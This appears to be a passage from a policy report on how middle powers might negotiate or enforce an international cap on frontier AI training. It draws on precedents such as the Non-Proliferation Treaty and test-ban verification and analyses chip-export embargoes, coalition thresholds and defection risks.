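The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was an earlier attempt to stop a dangerous technology from spreading without denying latecomers its benefits. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, first proposed such an agreement in 1958, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for one. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

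Ireland's reasoning resembled the case for a training cap. The country could not win a nuclear arms race, and every additional nuclear power made an accident or a war more likely. Ireland was willing to accept an unequal treaty because the alternative looked worse.

The inequality lay in a date. The treaty recognised as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1 January 1967, which meant the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members had to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. They received two main promises in exchange:

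- **Article IV** affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.
- **Article VI** commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

India objected that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was not a fair exchange. It had wanted a treaty that restrained both the countries with nuclear weapons and the countries without them, and in 1965 the General Assembly had endorsed an "acceptable balance" of obligations between the two. The final text let China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964, keep its arsenal, but would have required India to go without one permanently. India never signed, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974 and nuclear weapons in 1998.

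India's 1974 test also weakened Article IV for everyone else. The main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrict their sales, especially of equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. They could do so because the treaty promised only general cooperation and did not oblige any supplier to sell a particular thing. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had stayed outside the treaty and built a bomb, and this understandably annoyed treaty members that had kept their promises.

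Article VI set no deadline and no penalty. The world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing until the mid-1980s, when it reached about 70,000, and has since fallen to about 12,000. Most of that fall followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, and none of the five recognised nuclear states has disarmed.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons could at first put pressure on the nuclear states because the treaty was to last for 25 years, after which a majority of members would choose between extending it for fixed periods and making it permanent. Indonesia was among those that wanted fixed periods, so that the nuclear states would have to show progress toward disarmament each time. In May 1995 the members made the treaty permanent without a vote. Those without nuclear weapons received commitments that included a treaty banning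 nuclear tests and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has still not entered into force and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist, but the members without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

Even so, a country can benefit from a treaty that treats it unfairly, and Ireland was probably right to want the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. American security guarantees are part of the reason, but inspections and the shared rule against acquiring nuclear weapons also made it easier for neighbours to trust each other.

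A training cap could be fairer than the nuclear treaty because it would stop the leaders' training runs too, whereas the treaty never stopped the five recognised nuclear states from building more and better bombs. If the cap targets superintelligence, governments could also agree to it before anybody has that capability, so the agreement would not have to recognise any existing owners. A cap on hacking skill would have owners from the first day. But a promise of peaceful access like the one in Article IV would be harder to keep for AI than it was for reactors, because the same large AI model might design medicines and attack banks. Nuclear energy and nuclear weapons are at least different products, and inspectors can usually tell a civilian reactor programme from a weapons programme.

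### Terms that could limit exclusion

Every state should face the same ceiling, including for military and secret government projects. Otherwise, a cap would repeat the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states. But a ceiling on new training treats countries equally only if no one has already trained models far above it. If negotiators choose a low ceiling, they would also need to restrict how companies use their existing models or require the owners to share them. It would be simpler to start the ceiling near the largest existing training run and lower it later for everyone, but that would do little to prevent misuse and would require governments to accept that today's largest models are safe enough.

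A cap that lapsed after, say, five years unless members renewed it would give states without frontier models the regular leverage that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. It would also give the leading states a regular chance to leave. American and Chinese companies might stockpile chips and prepare very large training runs for the day the treaty ended, which could release five years of delayed progress at once. A better arrangement would keep the ceiling in place by default, but the leading states' right to use models above an agreed level would expire unless a majority of the other members approved their record on access. The US government would dislike this, but it would put the risk of delay on the states that can prevent it.

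The events of 2026 show that a guarantee of access would have to bind the supplier's government as well as the company, because Anthropic could not have refused the June order. It would also have to forbid bans based on nationality. It should cover new versions within a fixed time of their release, since a supplier could otherwise comply by offering Mythos 5 and reserving Mythos 5.1 for those it favors. It should also require notice and written reasons before a government cuts off anyone's access.

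The US would insist on an exception for national security, probably with some justification, because a universal right to a strong hacking model would help criminals and hostile governments. But the exception could be so broad that the right would have little effect. Under Lutnick's letter, a change in "circumstances" was enough to justify a new restriction. An independent panel might review each use of the exception while hospitals and cyber agencies kept access to the model. Storing copies abroad would give a stronger guarantee of access, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

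The G7's idea of trusted partners offers access without a cap, and it could be in place much sooner. It would help Canada and Italy but, as Chatham House points out, it would also increase other countries' fear of a gap between those with access and those without. Kenya might be outside an American scheme, just as it was missing from the published list of Mythos partners.

Benefit-sharing can bring money and services to countries that have no use for a frontier model of their own. A treaty might require developers near the limit to pay a share of their revenue into a fund for computing, health and education, or to supply permitted models cheaply to poor countries. In the worked comparison, raising the gain under a cap from 20 to 40 moves the break-even point from 0.77 to about 0.90, which would win over some fairly trusted allies.

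Such promises have a discouraging history. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and required mining companies to transfer technology to poorer states. The US refused to join, and stayed out even after governments dropped the compulsory transfers in 1994 to attract rich countries. Payments fixed in advance and made a condition of the leaders' right to keep selling abroad would be more reliable than a general duty to share, partly because importing states could enforce that condition at their own borders.

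Member states could pool money and scientists in a joint laboratory that trains models within the cap, studies how to control AI and gives its results to all members. The usual precedent is CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954. A joint laboratory would give researchers from Malaysia or Chile skills that no access contract provides. It could also narrow the gap in algorithms that would otherwise keep latecomers behind even if every state faced the same cap.

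Some governments might want to go further and let only the institution train models above the cap. No single country would then own the most capable AI, and if scientists later judged a larger system safe, every member would have a share in it. But this would create the kind of project the cap was meant to prevent, with the world's most powerful AI in one place. The host country could seize it, and a majority of members could use it against the rest. If the cap is on superintelligence, it should bind the institution too, at least until members have agreed how to decide that crossing it is safe. The institution's computing hardware should also be spread across several countries, so that no member could shut it off for the others.

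## Whether a coalition could press the US and China into an agreement

A fair treaty would achieve little without the United States and China, and neither has yet agreed to limit training. The most detailed plan for persuading them is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by ControlAI and Conjecture, a London AI safety company. It starts from Amadori and colleagues' argument that middle powers lose however the race ends, and sets out what those states could do about it together.

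### How the plan would work

Members would limit their own AI development first. For the rules, Conjecture and ControlAI point to articles IV to IX of the draft treaty that MIRI's *Summary* describes, which cover training runs, chips and research. MIRI expects the US and China to join early, however, while Conjecture and ControlAI assume that neither will want to. Their coalition would therefore put pressure on outsiders in three ways:

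1. **Trade restrictions.** Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.
2. **Escalating penalties.** As a country pursues more dangerous AI research outside the inspection system, members move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.
3. **Self-defence.** In extreme cases, members treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to respond with force.

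Coalition members would agree in advance on the penalty for each kind of research, and all impose it at the same time. A superpower would then know the penalty for each step and find it harder to single out one member for punishment.

The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government would risk little by signing. Spain, for example, could sign knowing that it would never have to confront the United States with Portugal as its only ally.

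Conjecture and ControlAI hope that as the coalition grows, staying outside will become harder, and that the US or China might eventually see that it could badly weaken the other by joining. China seems more likely to join first, because a freeze would stop the American lead from growing. But it would have to admit inspectors, and America's allies might balk at joining China in an embargo against the United States.

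The trade restrictions have some precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade in certain chemicals with non-members, and American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify it in 1997 partly to protect their exports. But the US had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons by then, so the trade rules helped persuade it to give up something it no longer wanted. Persuading it to give up AI would be much harder.

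The self-defence clause is the weakest part of the plan. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and some governments extend this to imminent attacks. Few would extend it to a research programme. Coalition members could agree among themselves that the right applied, but the US would still regard a strike on a data centre in Virginia as an act of war.

### Which groups would clear both thresholds

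The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to produce $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The UN puts the world's population at about 8.3 billion. A coalition would need about a fifth of each, or economies that produce about $24.7 trillion and have about 1.66 billion people.

| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Clears both? |
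|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| The 20 countries behind the September call | 16% | 6% | No |
| Those 20 and the rest of the EU | 26% | 9% | No |
| European Union and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 7% | 3% | No |

Some of the country figures come from a later IMF edition than the world total, so the shares of GDP could be off by about half a percentage point, which wouldn't change the results. Adjusting for local prices would lower the EU's share of GDP to about 14% and raise India's, but the two together would still qualify.

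The EU alone narrowly fails the GDP test and also fails the population test. The countries on the September list published by Finland's president fall well short on population. The European Commission's president also signed, and if all 27 EU members did too, the group would pass the GDP test but still need almost 900 million more people. Adding India would be enough, but without it the coalition would need something like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil together.

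The population threshold therefore makes India nearly indispensable. A coalition without it would need about a third of everyone who lives outside India, China and the United States. India did not sign the September call, and it stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the terms were unequal. It would probably want a lot in return for joining, such as a say in setting the limits and guaranteed access to any AI the limits allowed.

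The EU and India also have little room to lose a member. If Germany, France or Italy stayed out, the coalition's share of world GDP would fall below 20%. The EU imposes sanctions only when all its governments agree, so even a small member could hold up the penalties later. Japan and Britain would each add about 3.5 percentage points, and either would make the coalition much safer.

These thresholds measure how many people and how much trade a coalition represents, but not whether it can stop anyone from training a model. Outside the US and China, the four places that matter most to the chip supply have only 7% of world GDP and 3% of world population. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force while controlling only one major chokepoint, ASML. A better rule might add a third condition, that the members control at least two of the inputs AI chips require.

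### What the chip suppliers could withhold

Export controls would be the coalition's strongest means of pressure. The table gives estimates of what would happen if each of four companies stopped supplying the US and the chipmakers that serve it. The timings are approximate because nobody has tried this.

| Company | What a cutoff would stop | When it would bite | Size of the business at risk | Time to replace |
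|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, Netherlands | New machines for the finest circuits, then repairs | A year or more for new machines, months for repairs | Sales equal to nearly 3% of Dutch GDP | Five years or more |
| TSMC, Taiwan | Nearly all new AI processors | Three to six months | North American sales equal to nearly a tenth of Taiwan's GDP | Three to five years |
| SK Hynix, South Korea | Roughly half of high-bandwidth memory | Weeks to months | Part of an industry that earns about a quarter of South Korea's exports | One to three years |
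| Tokyo Electron, Japan | Machines that prepare wafers for lithography, then repairs | A year or more for new machines, months for repairs | Sales equal to under 0.5% of Japan's GDP | Two to four years |

ASML would be the hardest to replace. MIRI notes that China is trying to copy every step of AI chip production but is making slow progress because the hardware is so complex. A Dutch embargo would be slow to take effect, because chipmakers need a year or more to install a new machine and bring it into full production. Withholding spare parts and engineers would work faster. But ASML makes the light source for its best machines in San Diego, so Washington could stop it from building those machines for anyone.

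An embargo on the US alone would also fail to stop production of American AI chips, because ASML ships most of its best machines to Taiwan and South Korea, where other companies use them to make the parts for those chips. The Dutch would have to cut off those customers too, unless Taiwan and South Korea had already joined the coalition.

TSMC could do the most damage in the shortest time by cutting off American companies. It needs roughly three months to turn a blank wafer into finished circuits, and more time to package them with memory, so American companies would receive few new chips after about half a year. TSMC's plants in Arizona already make some advanced AI chips, and the US government might try to keep them running, but the plants would struggle without engineers, materials and packaging from Taiwan.

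Taiwan, however, is the supplier least able to take part. It relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and might lose them within weeks of announcing an embargo. It could not join the treaty in the usual way either, because neither India nor any EU country recognises it as a state.

The South Korean government would have to stop sales by both Samsung and SK Hynix, or American buyers would switch from one to the other. Micron, the third large maker of this memory, is American. It could not meet all the demand at first, but it would keep some production going and has factories it could expand.

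Tokyo Electron, which is less well known than the others, has a near-monopoly on the machines that coat a wafer with light-sensitive chemicals before lithography and develop the pattern afterwards. Chipmakers connect one to each of ASML's most advanced machines. Cutting off its sales would hurt Japan's economy less than similar cutoffs would hurt the other three. But smaller competitors make similar equipment, so customers could replace Tokyo Electron's machines sooner than ASML's.

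All this would put far more pressure on the United States than on China. Chinese companies already can't buy ASML's best machines, and they have little legal access to TSMC's most advanced production. But their purchases of older equipment make up about a third of ASML's sales and roughly two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's. Unless the coalition stopped those sales too, it would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up, and Washington could fairly accuse it of taking China's side.

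A cutoff would also leave American companies with the chips they already have. Suppose that each year their stock of chips had been doubling and better algorithms had been cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three. Their effective computing power would have been growing sixfold a year. Without new chips, it would still triple each year. It would reach nine times its starting level after two years instead of about 15 months, so the cutoff would have delayed them by about nine months.

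The real delay might be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and old chips wear out. It might be shorter if AI systems became much better at finding improvements on fixed hardware. In either case, a cutoff would only slow AI development for a while, so its main use would be to get the US and China to negotiate.

### Why members might defect

Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what it would take to stop a superpower, but calls the result "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps". A government that has banned chip exports has already taken most of the losses the strategy requires, and it can't recover them if the coalition fails. He adds that any member would gain a lot by defecting. For example, Washington could offer South Korea lower tariffs and guaranteed access to American models on the day it resumed shipments. Leicht calls using this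 leverage "economically suicidal", although he thinks governments might attempt it if AI left them desperate enough.

Defections would weaken a chip embargo less than they weaken most sanctions. A country under an oil embargo can buy from any producer that defects. But an AI chip requires Taiwanese fabrication, Dutch lithography machines and memory that mostly comes from Korea, so a Korean defection would not help Nvidia if TSMC had stopped production. One determined supplier could maintain the embargo until customers found a substitute.

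Each supplier would rather another country imposed the embargo. If one country's embargo is enough to bring about an agreement, Japan can support the coalition's aims, keep selling equipment, and let Taiwan or the Netherlands face the retaliation. The plan tries to prevent this by having all the suppliers act at once, which only works if each government still believes, when the embargo is due to start, that the others will join.

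Other members could pay for some of the damage. TSMC's North American customers spend roughly $90 billion a year with it, about a third of a percent of the combined GDP of the EU and India. A compensation fund that size would be expensive but possible. However, no fund could replace the US Navy, and losing American protection would matter more to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan than losing sales.

A critic of the plan argued in an online discussion that the US would pressure members one at a time and make it attractive to leave early. One of the plan's designers called this a good point that the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might keep members in but would also discourage governments from joining, particularly those already worried about the lack of an off-ramp.

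The designer's better answer was that members would need to believe deeply in the danger. A government would be hard to bribe if it thought that, even in the best outcome of superintelligence, the United States would absorb its country in practice, if not in law. That is probably true, but the belief would have to survive elections. Dutch voters might replace a coalition that was sure of the danger in 2027 with one that thought the idea absurd.

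MIRI's draft has an exit procedure that a coalition could adapt. A state that wants to leave must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the others may still act against it if it later races towards superintelligence. The coalition could also let each round of penalties lapse after six months unless members renewed it. This would give nervous governments the way out that Leicht finds missing, though Washington might then wait for the penalties to lapse.

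Import restrictions would hurt members differently, because European governments would be cutting their own hospitals and banks off from American models, as Washington did in June 2026, but for longer and from Chinese services as well. MIRI proposes offering members shared computing for beneficial AI and help with monitoring costs, which fall most heavily on small countries. But it expects the US and China to do much of the early work. Without them, a coalition would have less computing to share and more non-members to monitor.

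### Washington's plan to make partners choose

The US State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" suggests how Washington might treat a rival coalition. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report published on 15 August, says the department addressed the letter to 35 governments, all of which had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. About two dozen countries, including Japan, Australia and South Korea, had also joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group.

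The State Department's immediate concern was Kazakhstan, which had joined both the American group, Pax Silica, and its rival, the World AI Cooperation Organisation that President Xi Jinping launched in July. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing", officials wrote, telling governments to "choose deliberately". A country that also joined the Chinese group would lose its place in Pax Silica. The aim was to deny China resources in the race for the most capable AI.

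This supports the critics of the plan. American officials were prepared to punish partners just for belonging to another organisation, so they would surely respond more harshly to an embargo. They also planned to write to each government separately about its membership, and the coalition would have to withstand that kind of pressure. Japan and South Korea, which have two of the four companies in the table above, were already on the American side.

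But the department may never have sent the letter, and the threatened punishment would hurt much less than a tariff or the withdrawal of troops. Pax Silica members would lose the chance to share in certain AI investments, while governments that signed only the June statement would lose little beyond a symbolic association with the US.

Australia and Kazakhstan both signed the September call about five weeks after the report appeared, so Washington's displeasure evidently did not stop them from asking for an international institution that could verify what AI companies do. Their signatures don't show that they would join an embargo, because signing required almost no sacrifice. EconoTimes reported a November accord on AI supply networks between the US and eight partners, which suggests that some of the governments a coalition would need are becoming more closely tied to the American supply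 chain.

A coalition that had cut itself off from American AI could not count on Chinese models to replace it, even if its own rules allowed it to import them. According to AsiaOne, Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models.

### The danger of starting late

Economic pressure works best on a government that expects the race to be long. Suppose isolation would cost the United States 5% of its GDP, about $1.6 trillion a year. A president who thought superintelligence was ten years away would expect to lose $16 trillion by staying in the race. If the president thought it was two years away, the expected loss would be only about $3 trillion, which might seem well worth it for a chance to lead the world permanently.

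Conjecture and ControlAI acknowledge that once a superpower thinks superintelligence is within reach, even complete economic isolation may not stop it, and that more extreme measures may then be necessary. The designer who answered the critic would be surprised if governments could build the coalition fast enough to avoid using any of its penalties. The designer hoped that sanctions would at least give middle powers time to develop a military deterrent.

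That hope seems misplaced, because a government that believed it was about to win would have more reason to attack the coalition's weapons before they were ready. MIRI also warns that if one state rushes to build superintelligence and the others aren't sure they can stop it, those with enough chips may abandon the agreement and start racing to build it too.

MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world treats a country that pursues forbidden weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, endured severe sanctions and built the bomb anyway. It was poor and isolated, whereas the coalition would have to impose similar sanctions on the US, China or both, the world's two largest economies.

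The coalition already has little time. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which then took four years from signature to entry into force. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It may well miss that target, and such a system would not be superintelligence, but American leaders could still become confident of victory while the coalition was waiting for India's parliament to vote.

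Leicht thinks the best time for outside pressure has passed. Foreign rules can change how American companies behave when mid-level officials negotiate them quietly, as happened with European privacy law, but they become much harder to impose once presidents and voters care about the subject. AI is now near the top of the agenda in every large country. More public alarm at home would help a coalition, but the same attention would make it harder for an American president to give in.

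### What brokers and verifiers can do

Middle powers could try to help the US and China reach an agreement instead of forcing them into one. They could host talks, propose wording, train inspectors and develop ways to check what a data centre is doing. None of this requires an embargo, and Washington would have little reason to punish them for it.

The campaign against nuclear testing shows what this kind of work can achieve. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. In April, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Protests spread as scientists found fallout in milk and children's teeth.

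In 1962 eight non-aligned countries, including India, Sweden and Brazil, joined the disarmament talks in Geneva. The Americans wanted inspections to verify a ban on nuclear tests, which the Soviets feared would be used for spying. As a compromise, the eight proposed an international commission of scientists to study suspicious seismic signals, but the superpowers still could not agree on inspections. In July 1963 the US, the Soviet Union and Britain met in Moscow without the eight and agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

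Non-nuclear states helped make nuclear testing unpopular, although the Cuban missile crisis probably did more to bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Those states did not control what the treaty covered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union left out underground tests, the only kind they could not reliably detect from abroad, and the two superpowers later carried out more than a thousand of them. Washington and Beijing could similarly ban the largest AI training runs, which are easy to detect, and continue automated research in their existing data centres.

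Sweden then spent decades working on how to detect underground nuclear tests, a problem the 1963 treaty had avoided. It built a seismic observatory at Hagfors in the late 1960s, and in 1976 it proposed an international group of experts to work out how countries could detect such tests together. Swedish scientists chaired the group, which ran worldwide trials of data sharing in 1984, 1991 and 1995. When governments agreed on a complete test ban in 1996, they could base its monitoring network largely on methods the group had already tested. That network later detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

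The complete test ban has never entered into force, because good verification did not overcome the objections of governments that wanted to keep the option to test. But those governments could no longer use poor verification as an excuse, and the work cost Sweden far less than an embargo would have. A similar group for AI could start now with chip experts from Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If Trump and Xi wanted a deal in 2028, they would have inspection methods that neither side had designed.

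Verifying limits on AI would be harder in one important respect, because a training run produces nothing like the seismic waves that let scientists in Sweden detect an explosion under Nevada. Analysts can use satellite images to find a large data centre and estimate how much power it draws, but not to tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Outside scientists could develop tools to check this on their own, but they would need the host government's permission to install them or enter the building.

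Neutral hosts can also bring in companies whose governments stay away. OpenAI and Anthropic signed France's Paris declaration, as Stanciuc reported, although the US government did not. France got these signatures partly by asking for very little. Leicht also argues that organisations that openly advertise treaties as a way to constrain the US have led Washington to reject treaties it might otherwise have tolerated. A country that wants to broker an agreement would be wise to avoid close association with plans for an embargo.

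### Treaties with and without the great powers

Non-nuclear states have also tried going ahead without the nuclear powers. In July 2017, 122 countries voted at the UN to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 members, with well over a billion people between them. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and none has given up a weapon because of it.

The record of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is discouraging for anyone who hopes that numbers alone will move a superpower. Its supporters say it strengthens the moral case against nuclear weapons and has led some banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make them. But the treaty doesn't require members to stop trading with nuclear states. Conjecture and ControlAI want to add that kind of economic pressure, so the treaty's record does not prove that their coalition would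 fail. It does suggest that a milder version, in which many countries sign a ban on superintelligence and rely on shame to move the US and China, would achieve very little.

Governments have taken the opposite approach to autonomous weapons, keeping the great powers in the negotiations. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussions, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for such weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts now have two years to write a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

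The conference works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. That rule kept the countries with the most advanced weapons involved, but they used their position to slow the talks. Fifteen years of talks to reach a text that might bind nobody would almost certainly be too slow for AI training. A group of willing states could move faster, but like the 2017 treaty, their agreement would leave out the countries that mattered most.

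A workable compromise might be for willing states to finish the rules and inspection methods by themselves, and write the treaty so that it binds the US and China only once both have joined. Neither would then have to stop alone. This keeps the best feature of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, its conditional entry into force, but leaves out the embargo.

### Which danger would hold a coalition together

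MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares an agreement on AI to a wartime alliance, in which rivals work together because they face a greater enemy. Athens and Sparta, rivals for the leadership of Greece, fought together against the Persian invasion. Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany attacked it. MIRI observes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does.

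The comparison helps explain why a coalition on AI has been so hard to start. Persia and Japan had visible armies. MIRI accepts that superintelligence is not an external enemy of that kind and that the threat may not be clear enough yet, though it expects it to become clearer. It describes a possible future in which one superpower is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has serious doubts about building it. Middle powers would then have little need for an embargo.

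The coalition would have to hold together despite American offers to its members, and how easily they could refuse would depend on which capability the coalition wanted to cap. Hacking skill would be the worst choice. Every member's cyber agency wants the strongest model for its own defence, so Washington could break up the coalition by giving wavering governments early access to the capability they had agreed to cap. A limit on biological weapons skill would cause less disagreement, but hardly anyone would be willing to isolate the United States to get it.

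Members of a ban on superintelligence would give up nothing they have today, which makes it easier to sign. Its supporters also have the most reason to make heavy sacrifices, since they expect extinction or permanent domination if they fail. But members would fear different things. India might worry about American dominance, while Canada or Japan might worry much more about China's. The US could promise its allies protection and a share of the benefits, and some would take the Vassal's Wager.

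Loss of control is harder to address through bargaining. An American guarantee can protect South Korea from an American attack, assuming that Washington keeps its word, but not from a system that Americans can't stop. Washington and Beijing can also join an agreement on this danger without conceding that either has lost the race, because neither wants to build something it can't control. The governments that signed the September call have already named loss of control as their main concern, and each new incident would reinforce it.

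However, loss of control gives a coalition no obvious moment to act. Members would have to agree on what triggers a penalty before anyone had lost control, and governments that doubt the danger would want to wait for more evidence. Automated AI research is the most promising trigger, because the leading companies already measure their progress towards it and people who fear superintelligence want to restrict it too. Inspectors would still need to see inside the laboratories, so a coalition would have to get that access before it could enforce anything.

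The US would naturally respond by assuring its allies that American laboratories were safe. A coalition could accept that assurance on condition that its own inspectors could check it. If the US refused, doubtful members would have more reason to stay in the coalition, and if it agreed, the coalition would have much of the verification that a cap requires. Forethought lists the ability to press both superpowers to slow down as one advantage of keeping middle powers strong. Inspection is probably the most that a coalition could demand today without losing half its members.
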